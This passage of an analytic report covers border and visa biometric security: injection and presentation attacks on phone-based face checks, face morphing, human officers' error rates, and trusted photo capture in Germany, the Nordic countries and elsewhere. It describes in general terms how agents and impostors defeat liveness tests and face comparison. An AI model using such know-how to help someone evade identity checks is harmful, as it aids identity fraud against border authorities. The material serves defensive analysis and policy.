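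Most of the signs Prince lists are visible to an attentive person. Photos of monitors had wavy interference lines, reflections and sometimes the computer's icons. Suspected morphs made from at least one picture with glasses all had the same thin metallic frames with the lower rims missing. The same yellow shirt also appeared on one applicant after another, which a reviewer would notice only by comparing photos.

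Staff review the riskier applications and also sample those that would normally get no human review, on both sides of the software's thresholds. Otherwise, the department would learn only about attacks that the software had already flagged. The department stores up to three still frames from each live capture, even when the phone used video for the liveness test, so reviewers can't see how the face moved. Prince gives no counts, so the presentation shows the range of attacks but not how common each was.

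### Agents avoiding a rule

If the department's suspicion is right, many of these attackers were agents who wanted to avoid arranging a meeting, not to hide anyone's identity. In those cases the customer was the rightful holder of a genuine passport, so the face comparison could be correct even though the liveness test was wrong.

None of the three opponents in the earlier threat model for a gate fits this description. The agent gains time and fees, has the holder's full cooperation, and can obtain a good photo of the right person. An agent also submits many applications, so a month's fees may justify spending a week finding a trick that works. A department that planned only for impostors would underestimate both the number of attacks and the attackers' experience.

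The remedies also differ. Accredited agents can lose their licences, so an authority may achieve more by withdrawing accreditation than by buying a better detector. It could also search for the same face, or the same yellow shirt, across applications in different names.

Agents' shortcuts still matter to border security because someone who does want to hide an identity can use the same methods, or pay an agent who has perfected them. If 1,000 applications have suspicious photos, 990 from agents with absent customers and 10 from impostors, a reviewer who assumes that every one is an agent's shortcut will be right 99% of the time but miss every impostor. The false pictures also stay on file. If the authority later treats one as a trusted photo, for example to check a new passport for morphing, it will compare the passport with a picture that may itself be a morph.

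U.S. Customs and Border Protection believes that some applicants for ESTA, the US travel authorisation, upload bad pictures to its website on purpose, because these have let people bypass the face comparison. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) reports more than 8,000 invalid passport photos and more than 2,400 poor-quality images of passport data pages. At a gate, by contrast, an unusable photo would bring in an officer.

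The agency also found hundreds of ESTAs that intermediaries had obtained with fraudulent passport pages. Visa applicants then presented the printouts and claimed that the ESTA holder was their spouse. The fraud did not require anyone to travel on these ESTAs, so even a perfect gate would not have caught it. All of these cases involved pictures uploaded to a website, not images injected into a camera app. In December 2025, the agency proposed accepting applications only through its app, which reads the passport's chip and takes a live photo.

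### Securing a phone that the attacker owns

The ISO/IEC draft separates defences against injection itself from defences that examine the images, and recommends using both. An attacker then has to inject an image and also make it convincing enough to pass the examination.

Device attestation belongs to the first group. A secure part of the phone holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement that the phone is genuine and running unaltered software. The authority's server checks the signature before it accepts a photo. An ordinary emulator has no such key, so attestation should stop the simplest emulator attacks. However, the statement doesn't cover the scene in front of the camera. A genuine phone pointed at a monitor passes, so attestation would not have stopped the trivial attacks in Australia. It also can't exclude attackers who have found a flaw in the model of phone they use.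 Strict rules may also shut out honest people with old or unusual phones.

A protected capture app may check the phone for emulators, virtual cameras or signs that the owner has removed the operating system's restrictions. Its developers can also scramble the code to make it harder to study. The draft describes this partly as a way to waste the attacker's time, which is fair because the attacker has the app and can study it indefinitely. Encrypting the pictures protects them on the way to the server but doesn't help if the attacker replaced them before encryption.

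Injected images are still easier to defend against in an app than on a website. According to the draft, installing a false camera is harder on a phone than on a computer. An app can also use more of the camera's controls and read the phone's motion sensor, which may show that the phone is lying still while the picture shakes.

#### Unpredictable instructions

A challenge-response check stops prepared recordings more reliably when it can give more different instructions. If the app asks for five different head movements in random order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so one recording has a 1 in 120 chance of fitting. With a new random order each time and no limit on attempts, the attacker would have an even chance of success after about 83 tries. The server therefore has to limit attempts as well as choose the order, and it should encrypt the instructions so the attacker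 cannot read them in advance.

A live face swap still gets around head-turning tests. *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (InsiderPH, 2025) reports that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, published a test in December 2025 in which injected face swaps got past phone-based identity checks. The testers worked for iProov, which sells its own face checks and so had an interest in showing that head-turning tests are weak.

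The server can also send challenges to the device, making the camera change focus or the screen flash a random sequence of colours, and then check the picture for the effect. An impostor can't imitate this effect by moving their head. They would need software that simulates the change in focus or the reflected colours immediately, and according to the draft, live alterations should contain more flaws than prepared ones.

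#### The chip and the appointment

Reading the passport's chip protects the reference photo. The issuing state has signed the chip photo, so an agent who covers the printed photo with their own gains nothing if the software compares the live picture with the chip photo. The Australian trick depended on a passport without a chip. But reading the chip does not establish who is holding the phone, and the chip photo may still be a morph.

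Chip reading also has limits. Some passports have no chip, and some phones cannot read one. In the EU, rules on whether private companies may read the chip also vary between countries, according to Biometric Update's *EU cybersecurity agency outlines good practices for remote identity proofing*. An attacker can exploit these exceptions by presenting a passport without a chip or claiming that the chip is broken. An authority can reduce this risk by sending applicants without a readable chip to an office.

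Australia does something similar with a newer app for other visas. Applicants who cannot take an acceptable photo after several attempts have to go to a collection centre, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Immi App*. When the department expanded the app in November 2025, only people who had already given their face image and fingerprints could use it, Human Resources Online reported. The department can therefore compare the phone picture with an earlier one on file. By March 2026, the app was available in 47 countries, according to VisasNews' *Australian Immi App now available in 47 countries*.

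Appointments take up applicants' time and sometimes require a long journey, which the apps were supposed to spare them. Appointments also catch only the people whom the authority refers, so an injected picture that raises no suspicion never leads to one.

### What a test of injection defences measures

The standard for PAD tests covers only what people show to the camera. In November 2024, CEN published a European specification for injection, CEN/TS 18099, with an initial validity of three years. It excludes PAD tests and does not evaluate a device's cryptographic hardware, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*. A product could therefore pass the injection tests and still accept a photo of a monitor, or rely on unsound hardware for device attestation.

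The ISO/IEC draft, numbered 25456, builds on the European text. Its first version, from April 2025, sets three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Kinds of false material | Injection methods | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or 2–3 days at a test centre |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 days |

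An evaluation at the "basic" level thus includes no attacks. At the higher levels, the evaluators agree on a list of threats with the developer and then try to get past the system, including with attacks not on the list. An attack counts once they have made it work and repeated it. They do not estimate how often it would succeed, which is sensible when an attacker can choose the method and try again.

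The evaluators give each successful attack points for difficulty, first for discovering it and then for repeating it. Suppose an expert needs more than 25 working days (10 points for time and 5 for expertise), some restricted information (2) and specialised equipment (2) to discover an attack. Someone less expert can then repeat it within a day (3 + 2) using the same equipment (4). The attack scores 28 in total. A product at the substantial level only has to withstand attacks that score 39 or less, so it has to withstand this one.

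These scores fall as tools improve. An attack that scores 45 points today may score 30 once someone sells it ready-made, and an old certificate would not cover it. David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta regards the scoring as a partial safeguard because testers can lower an attack's score without rewriting the standard. Yambay's remarks appear in a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), which gives 2027 as the planned publication date for the international standard.

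Evaluators also measure how often a product rejects honest users. The draft gives 15% as an example of the maximum rate for passing. U.S. Customs and Border Protection expects about 14.5 million people a year to apply through its ESTA app. A 15% rate would reject almost 2.2 million honest applicants, so a product could pass this part of the test and still be impractical for a large border agency.

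### How common injection is

Official publications from 2025 and 2026 confirm the threat but give little idea of its scale. Prince reports emulator attacks but gives no numbers, and the American figures concern uploads. A December 2025 study by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, found that criminals were using deepfakes to get past biometric identity checks, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026). NIST added controls against injection to its digital identity guidelines in 2025. By July 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, had criteria for checking compliance with the new requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

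The figures on injection attacks come from companies that sell defences. The security company Group-IB recorded 8,065 injection attempts against one financial institution between January and August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. That is about 33 a day, but a few persistent people could have made most of them.

iProov advertises a 1,151% rise in injection attacks on iPhones and other Apple devices between the second halves of 2024 and 2025, in iProov's *2026 Threat Intelligence* (2026). A rise from 2 attacks to 25 would be about as steep, so the percentage means little without the starting number.

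Figures from another vendor, Entrust, are hard to reconcile. In a November 2025 press release, *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025), Entrust announced a 40% increase in injection attacks over a year. A separate Entrust report describes a jump in suspected attacks in late 2023 and 2024, followed by a stable rate through 2024 and 2025. The two may use different periods or count different things. The total can also rise by 40% while the rate stays level if the company checks 40% more people.

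These companies can count only the attacks they notice, and most of those are against banks and other private customers. A visa service attracts different people, including agents with a tour group to process, so even an accurate attack rate for banks would be a poor guide to the rate for visas. Australia's sampling of applications that looked normal could produce a better estimate for its own service, if the department published how many it examined and how many turned out to be false.

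## What human officers catch

Human officers, whom critics of automation often name as the remedy for a gate's mistakes, can correct a wrongful refusal. But when a gate wrongly accepts an impostor, it opens without an officer comparing the faces. Supervising staff can override a gate, as *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* notes, but they would first need a reason to suspect the traveller.

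The protection that officers add, at the desk behind the gates and in the passport office, depends on how well they can judge a stranger's face.

### Friends and strangers

People are extremely accurate at recognising faces they know. They have seen a friend's face in many lights and moods, so they can tell which differences between two photos don't matter. An officer has only a stranger's live face and one old photo, and must guess whether a difference comes from ageing or from a different person. Even with good photos taken on the same day, people typically get 10–20% of comparisons of strangers' faces wrong, according to *Face matching in a long task*.

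White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that people underestimate how hard it is to match strangers' faces because they recognise friends so easily. Officers also rarely find out when they were wrong, so they have little chance to learn from experience.

### Passport officers in Sydney

White and colleagues tested 30 officers who issue passports in Sydney. Students came to their desks as applicants, and each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed the person in front of them. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the false ones.

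The test was easier than real work in some ways. The valid photos were only days old, and the researchers chose each false one from just 17 people of the same sex. A real impostor can search more widely for a look-alike.

In a later test with pairs of photos, some taken two or more years apart, officers and untrained students together recognised only 71% of the genuine pairs and rejected 89% of the false ones. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general population. Years of service made no difference in any of the tests.

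*When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) cites another, larger study in which passport officers did better than novices. Officers also did better than novices in a German study, but those with longer service did worse than those with shorter service.

An officer who can overrule a gate may admit many more impostors with random stolen passports than the gate would. Suppose 1,000 such impostors arrive at a gate with a false match rate of 0.1%. The gate admits one and sends 999 to an officer. At the Sydney error rate of 14%, the officer accepts about 140 of them. The true number should be lower, because a real border officer can take longer than ten seconds, ask questions and repeat the software check.

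### Checking the software's matches

Some agencies have staff review matches as well as refusals, for instance after a watchlist alert. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how many false matches such a review would catch. They showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of different people whom four commercial recognisers had scored as matches, mixed with some genuine pairs.

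The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would pass only a fairly loose threshold (a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000) and 21% of those that would pass a very strict one (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million). Only the closest look-alikes pass a stricter threshold, and people also find them harder to tell apart. The reviewers recognised 67% of the genuine pairs, which means that much of their success with the false ones came from a readiness to answer "different".

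Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human review less effective, but fewer false matches get through overall, so this is no reason to loosen the threshold. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept roughly 90. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would accept about two.

Reviewing a list of possible matches is harder. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested passport officers who check an average of 60 such lists a day, each produced by searching a photo database for a new applicant's face. The officers made errors on about half of the lists and did no better than students. Their accuracy matters for the proposal to find morphs by searching past applicants, because somebody has to interpret the results.

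### Morphs in front of professionals

*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of professionals, recruited from more than 40 countries. In the first experiment, participants compared a suspect photo with a trusted one and decided whether the suspect photo was a morph. In the second, they saw only the suspect photo. The researchers had retouched many of the morphs to remove visible flaws.

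| Group | Two photos: people | Correct | One photo: people | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 26 | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 150 | 63.5% | 137 | 56.7% |
| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 30 | 57.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 34 | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 25 | 61.5% |
| ID experts | 53 | 63.1% | 50 | 57.2% |
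| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 39 | 64.6% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% | – | – |
| **All professionals** | **469** | **64.1%** | **410** | **59.0%** |

Random guessing would give 50%. Only 30 border guards were tested, so their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 71%. The paper also lists the same two averages for border guards and for a miscellaneous group omitted here, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

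The averages are less informative than they look, because they appear to count every answer equally and most of the test items contained a morph. The paper lists morphs in 384 of the 400 pairs and 120 of the 180 single photos. Someone who answered "morph" every time would have scored 96% in the first experiment and 67% in the second, well above the average professional in both.

With two photos, people missed 35–39% of the morphs, depending on the type. With one photo, they missed 32–39% and wrongly flagged 45% of the genuine digital photos and 60% of the genuine scanned ones. A passport office could not act on these suspicions, because about half of its honest applicants would be flagged. The better of two differential detectors caught all of the same morphs and wrongly flagged 4–6% of the genuine photos, but the other detector flagged every photo.

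### When a warning helps

Untrained people often accept a morph if nobody has told them to expect one. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017), 28 people playing passport inspectors accepted equal blends of two faces as a match 68% of the time. Another 42 people were first told about morphs, shown examples and taught to look for the ghostly outline of a second face. They accepted only 21% of the blends, still well above the 8% for an unaltered photo of someone else.

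Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, found a similar gain when people had no trusted photo to compare with. At first, participants spotted about half the morphs. After brief guidance, one group spotted 71%, and a group that also practised with feedback spotted 79%. False alarms fell from about a quarter of genuine photos to 7%.

Nobody had retouched these crude morphs, so their ghostly outlines were still visible. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, repeated the training with morphs they had cleaned up in photo-editing software, and the benefit disappeared. During practice, people picked the morph out of two pictures 51% of the time, compared with 89% for the crude ones. In a second experiment, people who had read a page of tips got 57% right and those who had not got 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.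 A forger who cares about the result will retouch the morph, so this study is a better guide than the more encouraging one.

Kramer and colleagues also tried a live version, in which students approached 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each of them one passport-sized picture and asked whether it was a photo of the student. People said yes to 83% of the true photos, 49% of the morphs and 16% of the photos of someone else. When asked whether there was any reason not to accept the picture as ID, only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph mentioned anything like computer manipulation. After reading the tips, 64% of those shown a morph identified it as one, but 36% of those shown a true photo also called it a morph.

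The share of people asked who accepted a morph ranged from none to all, depending on the student and the morph. In most pairs, the morph worked noticeably better for one contributor than for the other.

### Choosing people and training them

The Sydney officers did poorly on average, but some made no mistakes and others scored below 70%. White and colleagues therefore recommend hiring people who are good at matching faces, an ability that tends to be stable from one test to the next.

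Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, also have an advantage in detecting manipulated photos. *Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces* (Busch, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compared 89 super-recognisers with 92 ordinary people. The super-recognisers did better both when half of the suspect photos were manipulated and when a quarter were.

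An agency that needs staff to spot morphs should still test them on morphs. In Robertson and colleagues' 2017 experiment, some people who matched ordinary faces perfectly were very poor at spotting morphs. People who were better at noticing that two photos showed different people also tended to be better at spotting morphs, but the correlation was only moderate.

The case for training is weaker. Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a course in comparing faces feature by feature, with no visible benefit. Godage and colleagues found no reliable link between length of training and score, though the face comparison experts outperformed the other professionals.

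Practice looked more promising in that study. The average score in the two-photo experiment rose from 57.5% over the first hundred pairs to 69.5% over the last hundred. Frøy Løvåsdal, a Norwegian police adviser and one of the researchers, told NTNU, the Norwegian university behind the study, that people improved just by taking part. But participants saw their running score and nearly every pair contained a morph, so some may only have learned to answer "morph" more often, which at a border would mean flagging more genuine passports.

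### Putting people and software together

Pooling several people's judgements of the same photo can improve accuracy. If seven people were each right 65% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 80% of the time. Real people tend to misjudge the same photos, which reduces the gain. Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues (2022), in *Crowd-powered Face Manipulation Detection*, pooled the answers of up to seven participants and reached high accuracy, especially when they gave more weight to more confident answers. But seven officers per photo would require a lot of staff, and *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) found no evidence that anyone pools judgements in practice.

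Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, combined single human judgements with a detector's score. Their 787 participants compared trusted photos with suspect ones, some of them morphed, retouched or face-swapped. Half of the suspect photos in the first test were manipulated, and a quarter in the second. One method used a classifier to weigh the two scores for every photo. Another averaged the two scores, but used the human judgement only when the detector's score was on the "manipulated" side of its threshold and not far from it. The researchers set this range to include about 20% of photos.

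The miss and false-alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

| | Test 1: correct | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Test 2: correct | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 65.5% | 26% | 43% | 65.3% | 15% | 41% |
| Software alone | 75.0% | 10% | 40% | 75.0% | 27% | 24% |
| Classifier, every photo | 79.0% | 37% | 5% | 84.8% | 32% | 10% |
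| People for doubtful photos only | 79.1% | 17% | 25% | 79.8% | 29% | 17% |

Both combinations of people and software got more photos right than the software alone, but both missed more manipulated ones. The whole gain came from clearing genuine photos. The second method could only gain this way, because people saw only the photos that the software was about to flag and had no chance to flag any others. Officers behind a gate are in much the same position. Overall accuracy is also a poor target when manipulation is uncommon. Calling every photo in the second test genuine would have scored 75%, the same as the software.

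Selecting the best performers helped a little. The top 5%, chosen by their scores on the other test, got 70% right in the first test and 74% in the second.

Ibsen and colleagues combined the scores mathematically, so no participant knew what the software had concluded, whereas an officer usually does. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed people a recogniser's answers for 160 pairs of faces and told them it was more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. The recogniser got every pair right but no participant did, so each must have overruled at least one correct answer. In earlier experiments that Mueller and colleagues review, people also tended to follow software when it was wrong. Officers may therefore add their own errors without reliably catching the software's.

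### Rare impostors and frequent false alarms

Most laboratory tests contain far more fraud than a border does, and people miss more impostors when impostors are rare. In one experiment cited by Mueller and colleagues, participants missed about 25% of false identities when these made up half the trials, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth.

The cause seems to be a shift in what people accept rather than careless looking. An officer has something like a gate's threshold for how much resemblance is enough. Suppose perceived resemblance follows a bell curve, with genuine pairs averaging two standard deviations above false ones. An officer who sets the threshold halfway between the averages wrongly accepts 16% of impostors and wrongly rejects 16% of honest travellers. Weeks of seeing almost only honest travellers may lead the officer to lower the threshold by one standard deviation. That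 cuts wrongful rejections to about 2% but raises wrongful acceptances to 50%, even though the officer sees faces as well as before.

Weatherford and colleagues found the same pattern in security professionals as in novices, although their first experiment included only 24 professionals. In earlier studies, warnings, extra time to reconsider and brief periods of frequent false IDs did not solve the problem. Telling people after each decision whether they were right, which mostly confirms that the last ID was authentic, made it worse in one of those studies.

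Even a tenth is far higher than the share of passengers with a false ID at a real border, which *You shall not pass* puts at under 1%. The paper concludes that laboratory studies probably understate how often officers miss impostors. Impostors are more common among travellers whom a gate has refused than in the whole queue, but in the earlier example of ten impostors and 10,000 wrongly refused travellers, they are still only about one in 1,000.

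Long sessions and time pressure make people considerably less accurate at spotting mismatches, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. *Face matching in a long task* found that neither enforced breaks nor changing desks kept accuracy from falling. Trinh, Dunn and White (2022), in *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, found that matching names also made people more likely to decide that two faces matched, and an impostor with a borrowed passport will give the name printed in it.

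The evidence on false alarms is less direct. Mueller and colleagues note that people rely less on an automated aid they know to be inaccurate, which suggests that officers would stop taking a morph detector seriously if it kept flagging honest travellers. With only one real morph in about 140 alarms, an officer who let every flagged traveller through would be right 139 times and would probably never learn of the one mistake.

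## Trusted photo capture and combined defences

Officers and morph detectors both have to work from a photo that somebody else chose. A passport office can avoid this problem through trusted capture, which means taking the photo itself, or controlling who takes it and how it reaches the office, so that the applicant cannot alter it. Ngan and Grother count trusted capture among the most effective defences against morphs. It should work equally well against a computed photo like McAfee's, because that attack also depends on the applicant handing in a file or a print. Applicants can still choose their make-up and hairstyle for the photo.

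### Offices, photographers and booths

In attended capture, the applicant comes to an office, where a clerk takes the photo or watches a machine take it. Nobody can hold a tablet showing a morph up to the camera without the clerk noticing. The main drawbacks are that applicants have to make an appointment and travel to the office.

A certified photographer can save the applicant a long journey. Ngan and Grother suggest that trained and vetted photographers work in places such as town halls and post offices and send each photo straight to the passport office. The applicant never handles the file, but the photographer could be bribed or careless with a password. A smuggling network needs only one studio that will accept a morph, and a country with 3,000 certified studios would have three if one in 1,000 were dishonest.

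A secured booth takes the photo and sends it to the authority without anyone handling it. The booth must encrypt the photo and resist tampering. It also needs presentation attack detection (PAD), since an unwatched applicant could show it a morph on a screen. Ngan and Grother therefore trust unattended capture less than attended capture. Applicants' own phones are even harder to secure, as the Australian travel app showed. The EU research project iMARS advises states to avoid mobile enrolment until it is mature (Ong-de Jong, 2025, *The iMARS Project*).

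| | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended capture | Altered photos, and fakes shown to the camera | Staff time, appointments, travel | Dishonest staff; applicants using a false identity |
| Certified photographer | Alteration by the applicant | A studio fee, vetting, a secure connection | Dishonest photographers and stolen logins; false identities |
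| Secured booth | Alteration of the file by anyone | The machine and its upkeep | Fakes that the booth's software misses; false identities |

False identities appear in every row because trusted capture proves only that the photo shows the person who sat in front of the camera. Someone who applies with another person's name and papers will get a passport containing a genuine photo of themselves. Gates will then match them easily, and morph detectors will not flag the photo because it is not a morph.

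This is hard to prevent, as Sweden's rules show. A regulation by the Swedish police (Polismyndigheten, 2021) lets an applicant who has no accepted identity document bring someone to vouch for them, such as a parent, a spouse, an adult sibling or an employer of at least a year. The person vouching must show their own identity document, but could still lie. *Who's there?* (Swedish National Audit Office, 2024) reviewed six Swedish agencies and concluded that their work on establishing the identity of people entering the country was not effective enough. iMARS recommends searching all existing passport photos, which helps if the applicant already has a passport under another name, but the search cannot recognise a face that the state has never photographed.

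### Norway and Sweden

Norwegian applicants must not bring a photo. Staff photograph everyone at the appointment, including babies, according to Politiet's *Huskeliste*, the police's checklist for applicants. The police and Norway's foreign missions also photograph people who apply for visas and residence permits, as UDI's *Photo/passport photo* explains.

Norway had decided to cut its passport offices from 141 to 77, Politiforum reported, but by October 2024 it was adding some back. In *Spørsmål nr. 86 til skriftlig besvarelse fra stortingsrepresentant Mari Holm Lønseth*, the justice minister, Mehl (2024), told parliament that some people had to travel a long way, which was especially hard on families because the youngest children's passports last only two years. The government had decided to offer passports at 15 more police stations. The Sauda station took 58 passport orders that September,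 so some of these sites serve very few people for the equipment they need.

In Sweden, the police take the photo and the prints of the two index fingers. The Swedish Tax Agency (Skatteverket), which issues identity cards, also photographs its applicants. It wants to be completely certain that the person applying is the one pictured on the card, according to its *Svar på vanliga frågor*.

In June 2022, Swedes waited an average of 11 weeks for a passport appointment, and printing the passport could take another three months, according to The Local's *How long is it now taking to renew a Swedish passport?* (2022). The average wait had been 17.6 weeks only a week earlier, so neither figure is a good guide to a normal year. Citizens abroad depend on embassies, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Criticism of Sweden's embassy in London for inadequate service and accessibility* attributed long waits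 at the London embassy largely to a lack of capacity.

Only part of this cost should be attributed to taking photos in person. A country that puts fingerprints in its passports already needs most applicants to come in person, and photographing them during the same visit adds a few minutes. The extra cost is much higher where people can renew by post.

### Finland and Iceland

In Finland, the photo studio usually sends the passport photo directly to the police, but applicants can also upload their own, according to *Submitting passport photographs*, the Finnish police's guidance. The police advise against this because they have to reject many home-made photos for poor quality, not because of morphing, so their advice would not deter someone with a well-made morph.

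Finns applying from abroad have to supply the studio's photo themselves because foreign studios cannot send photos to the police server, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Online application for a passport or an identity card*. Finland Abroad's *Required attachments to the application for a passport or an identity card* also lists a photo. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) described Finland's plan to have studios sign photos digitally as one solution to morphing. Signing protects only photos that come from studios, so an attacker will use another route if applicants are allowed one.

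In an unusual compromise, Iceland lets a licensed photographer email the photo to the district commissioner's office, but the office always takes its own for comparison, according to District Commissioners' *Licenses*. This lets studios keep their customers and gives the office a trusted photo to check the studio's against.

### Germany since May 2025

Fraunhofer IGD's *Passport photos at passport offices only?* explained in 2020 that Germans could photograph themselves against a white wall with a self-timer, and offices would accept the photo if it met the formal rules. Parliament changed the law that November, but the new rules took effect only on 1 May 2025. Offices now accept only photos that they take themselves or that photographers send digitally. The Federal Ministry of the Interior gives the risk of forged photos as the reason.

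The choice of routes was a compromise with photographers' associations, according to ICAO's *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025), a presentation by the interior ministry. A registered photographer logs in with an electronic identity card, uploads the encrypted photo to a certified cloud service and gives the customer a square barcode, which the passport office uses to retrieve the photo. More than 3,200 photo businesses had registered before the rules took effect, according to heise online's *Digital photos only*.

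Applicants can instead pay 6 euros to use a machine at the office. The state printer developed one called PointID, which films the applicant for a second and picks the best of up to 30 images. The federal government supplies the machines to municipalities free of charge and expected to have installed about 9,000 by the end of 2025. DIHK, the umbrella body for German chambers of commerce, puts the cost at 171 million euros for about 10,000 machines, or roughly 17,000 euros each. Germany issues around 14 million identity documents a year. If half of them used a 6-euro photo from an office machine, the fees would equal the cost of the machines after about four years.

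Encryption stops anyone from altering the photo on its way to the office, but the photographer can alter it before uploading it. DIHK, which opposes the state printer's advantage over private businesses, therefore goes too far when it argues that digital transmission already ensures that no morphs reach official documents. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* lists untrustworthy service providers and mistakes by officials as remaining weaknesses, although the institute develops software to detect morphs and so has an interest in morphs remaining a problem.

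The change was also slow to reach every office. Offices captured about half of the August 2025 photos on site, while the rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. The scans suggest that some offices were still accepting prints, although the transition period had ended on 31 July. Finding space for the machines has also been difficult because staff must be able to see them at all times, which rules out many lobbies and waiting rooms.

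Whether these defences are worth the money depends on how many morphs there would be without them, and surveys of officials give very different counts. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that about half of 20 agencies that answered an iMARS questionnaire had never found a morph, and the other half had found between one and five. But 10 of the 112 people who answered a survey at a NIST conference said they had seen more than 200 incidents in 2024. Respondents may have counted different things, and several could have been describing the same cases.

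### The United States

In the procedure that Mei Ngan described to ICAO in late 2024, an American applicant can still mail a printed photo to the passport office. Changing this would be a large undertaking, since Americans held 155 million passports in March 2023, according to *Document Design Best Practices for Secure Documents* (Yates, 2023). But post offices, county clerks and libraries already accept passport applications for the State Department, and Ngan and Grother propose putting certified photographers in places like these. People who now renew by mail would lose the most convenience.

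### Ten years of old photos

A new capture rule doesn't affect passports that have already been issued. If passports last ten years and a country issues the same number every month, only about 16% of those in use after 19 months will have been issued under the new rule. Germany's rule had applied for 19 months by December 2026, and its last ten-year passports with a paper photo will expire around mid-2035. An applicant who knew the rules were about to change could also have renewed early and obtained a passport with a morphed photo that was valid for another ten years.

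Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* reports that Ngan made the same point in 2020, saying that live enrolment would not deal with morphs already in the system. These passports also become harder to check as they age. Frøy Løvåsdal, the Norwegian police adviser, said at the iMARS workshop that both people and algorithms struggle as a passport approaches ten years old.

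Shorter passport validity would take old photos out of use sooner. Menon Economics, a consultancy that examined passport validity for Norway, considered benefits such as faster adoption of security improvements and fewer opportunities for identity crime, but did not estimate their monetary value. Halving the validity would also double the number of appointments needed in countries that have struggled to offer enough.

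### The weakest issuer

A gate has to accept passports from many states, including those that let applicants supply their own photos. Even if Austria, Poland and Canada had photographed all their own citizens in person, this would not have stopped any of the Albanian travellers with morphed Slovenian passports.

Suppose ten countries each issue 100 morphed passports a year and nine of them adopt trusted capture. The total falls from 1,000 to 100 if the fraudsters in those nine countries give up, but stays at 1,000 if they all move to the tenth. The actual total would probably be somewhere in between, because to move, an impostor needs a helper who looks similar enough and is entitled to the tenth country's passport, and that passport must be usable for the intended journey. Trusted capture therefore protects the reputation of a country's own passports more reliably than it protects the country's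 borders.

No rule obliges all EU countries to close this gap. Busch quotes a 2019 EU regulation on identity cards, whose introductory text says only that member states "could consider" taking facial images by live enrolment. Weak identity cards matter for passports too, because someone can use an identity card to apply for a passport. Panellists at an iMARS workshop wanted the same protection for all identity documents, according to Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks*.

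A gate can skip morph detection for passports from issuers that take the photo themselves, as Ngan and Grother suggest. If 60% of travellers hold such passports, this cuts false morph alarms by 60%. The list of issuers has to distinguish between ways of submitting the photo as well as between countries, because a Finnish passport might contain a studio's photo or one that the applicant uploaded.

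### Fingerprints and irises

A fingerprint check can expose an impostor however good the morph is, because the impostor's fingerprints will not match those the helper gave at the passport office. It also stops a look-alike with a borrowed passport, whom no morph detector can catch, and can tell identical twins apart, since their fingerprints differ.

However, fingerprints are often missing from the chip, because the passport standard requires a face image but makes fingerprints and irises optional. Even when fingerprints are present, the issuing state can restrict which other countries may read them. An impostor could therefore choose a passport without readable prints, just as one could choose an issuer that accepts applicants' photos.

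The order of the checks also matters. Taking fingerprints only after a failed face comparison does not stop an impostor with a good morph, who passes the face comparison and never reaches the fingerprint reader. To stop that person, the gate must check the fingerprints of everyone, or at least of everyone whose passport might contain a morph. According to Biometric Update, Ngan has cited Singapore's Changi Airport as an example of checking more than one biometric.

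Fingerprints need trusted capture too. NIST warns in slides that people can morph, fake or inject fingerprints captured with a phone. A state that moved fingerprint collection from the office to applicants' own devices would lose much of this defence's strength.

### Live photos from earlier crossings

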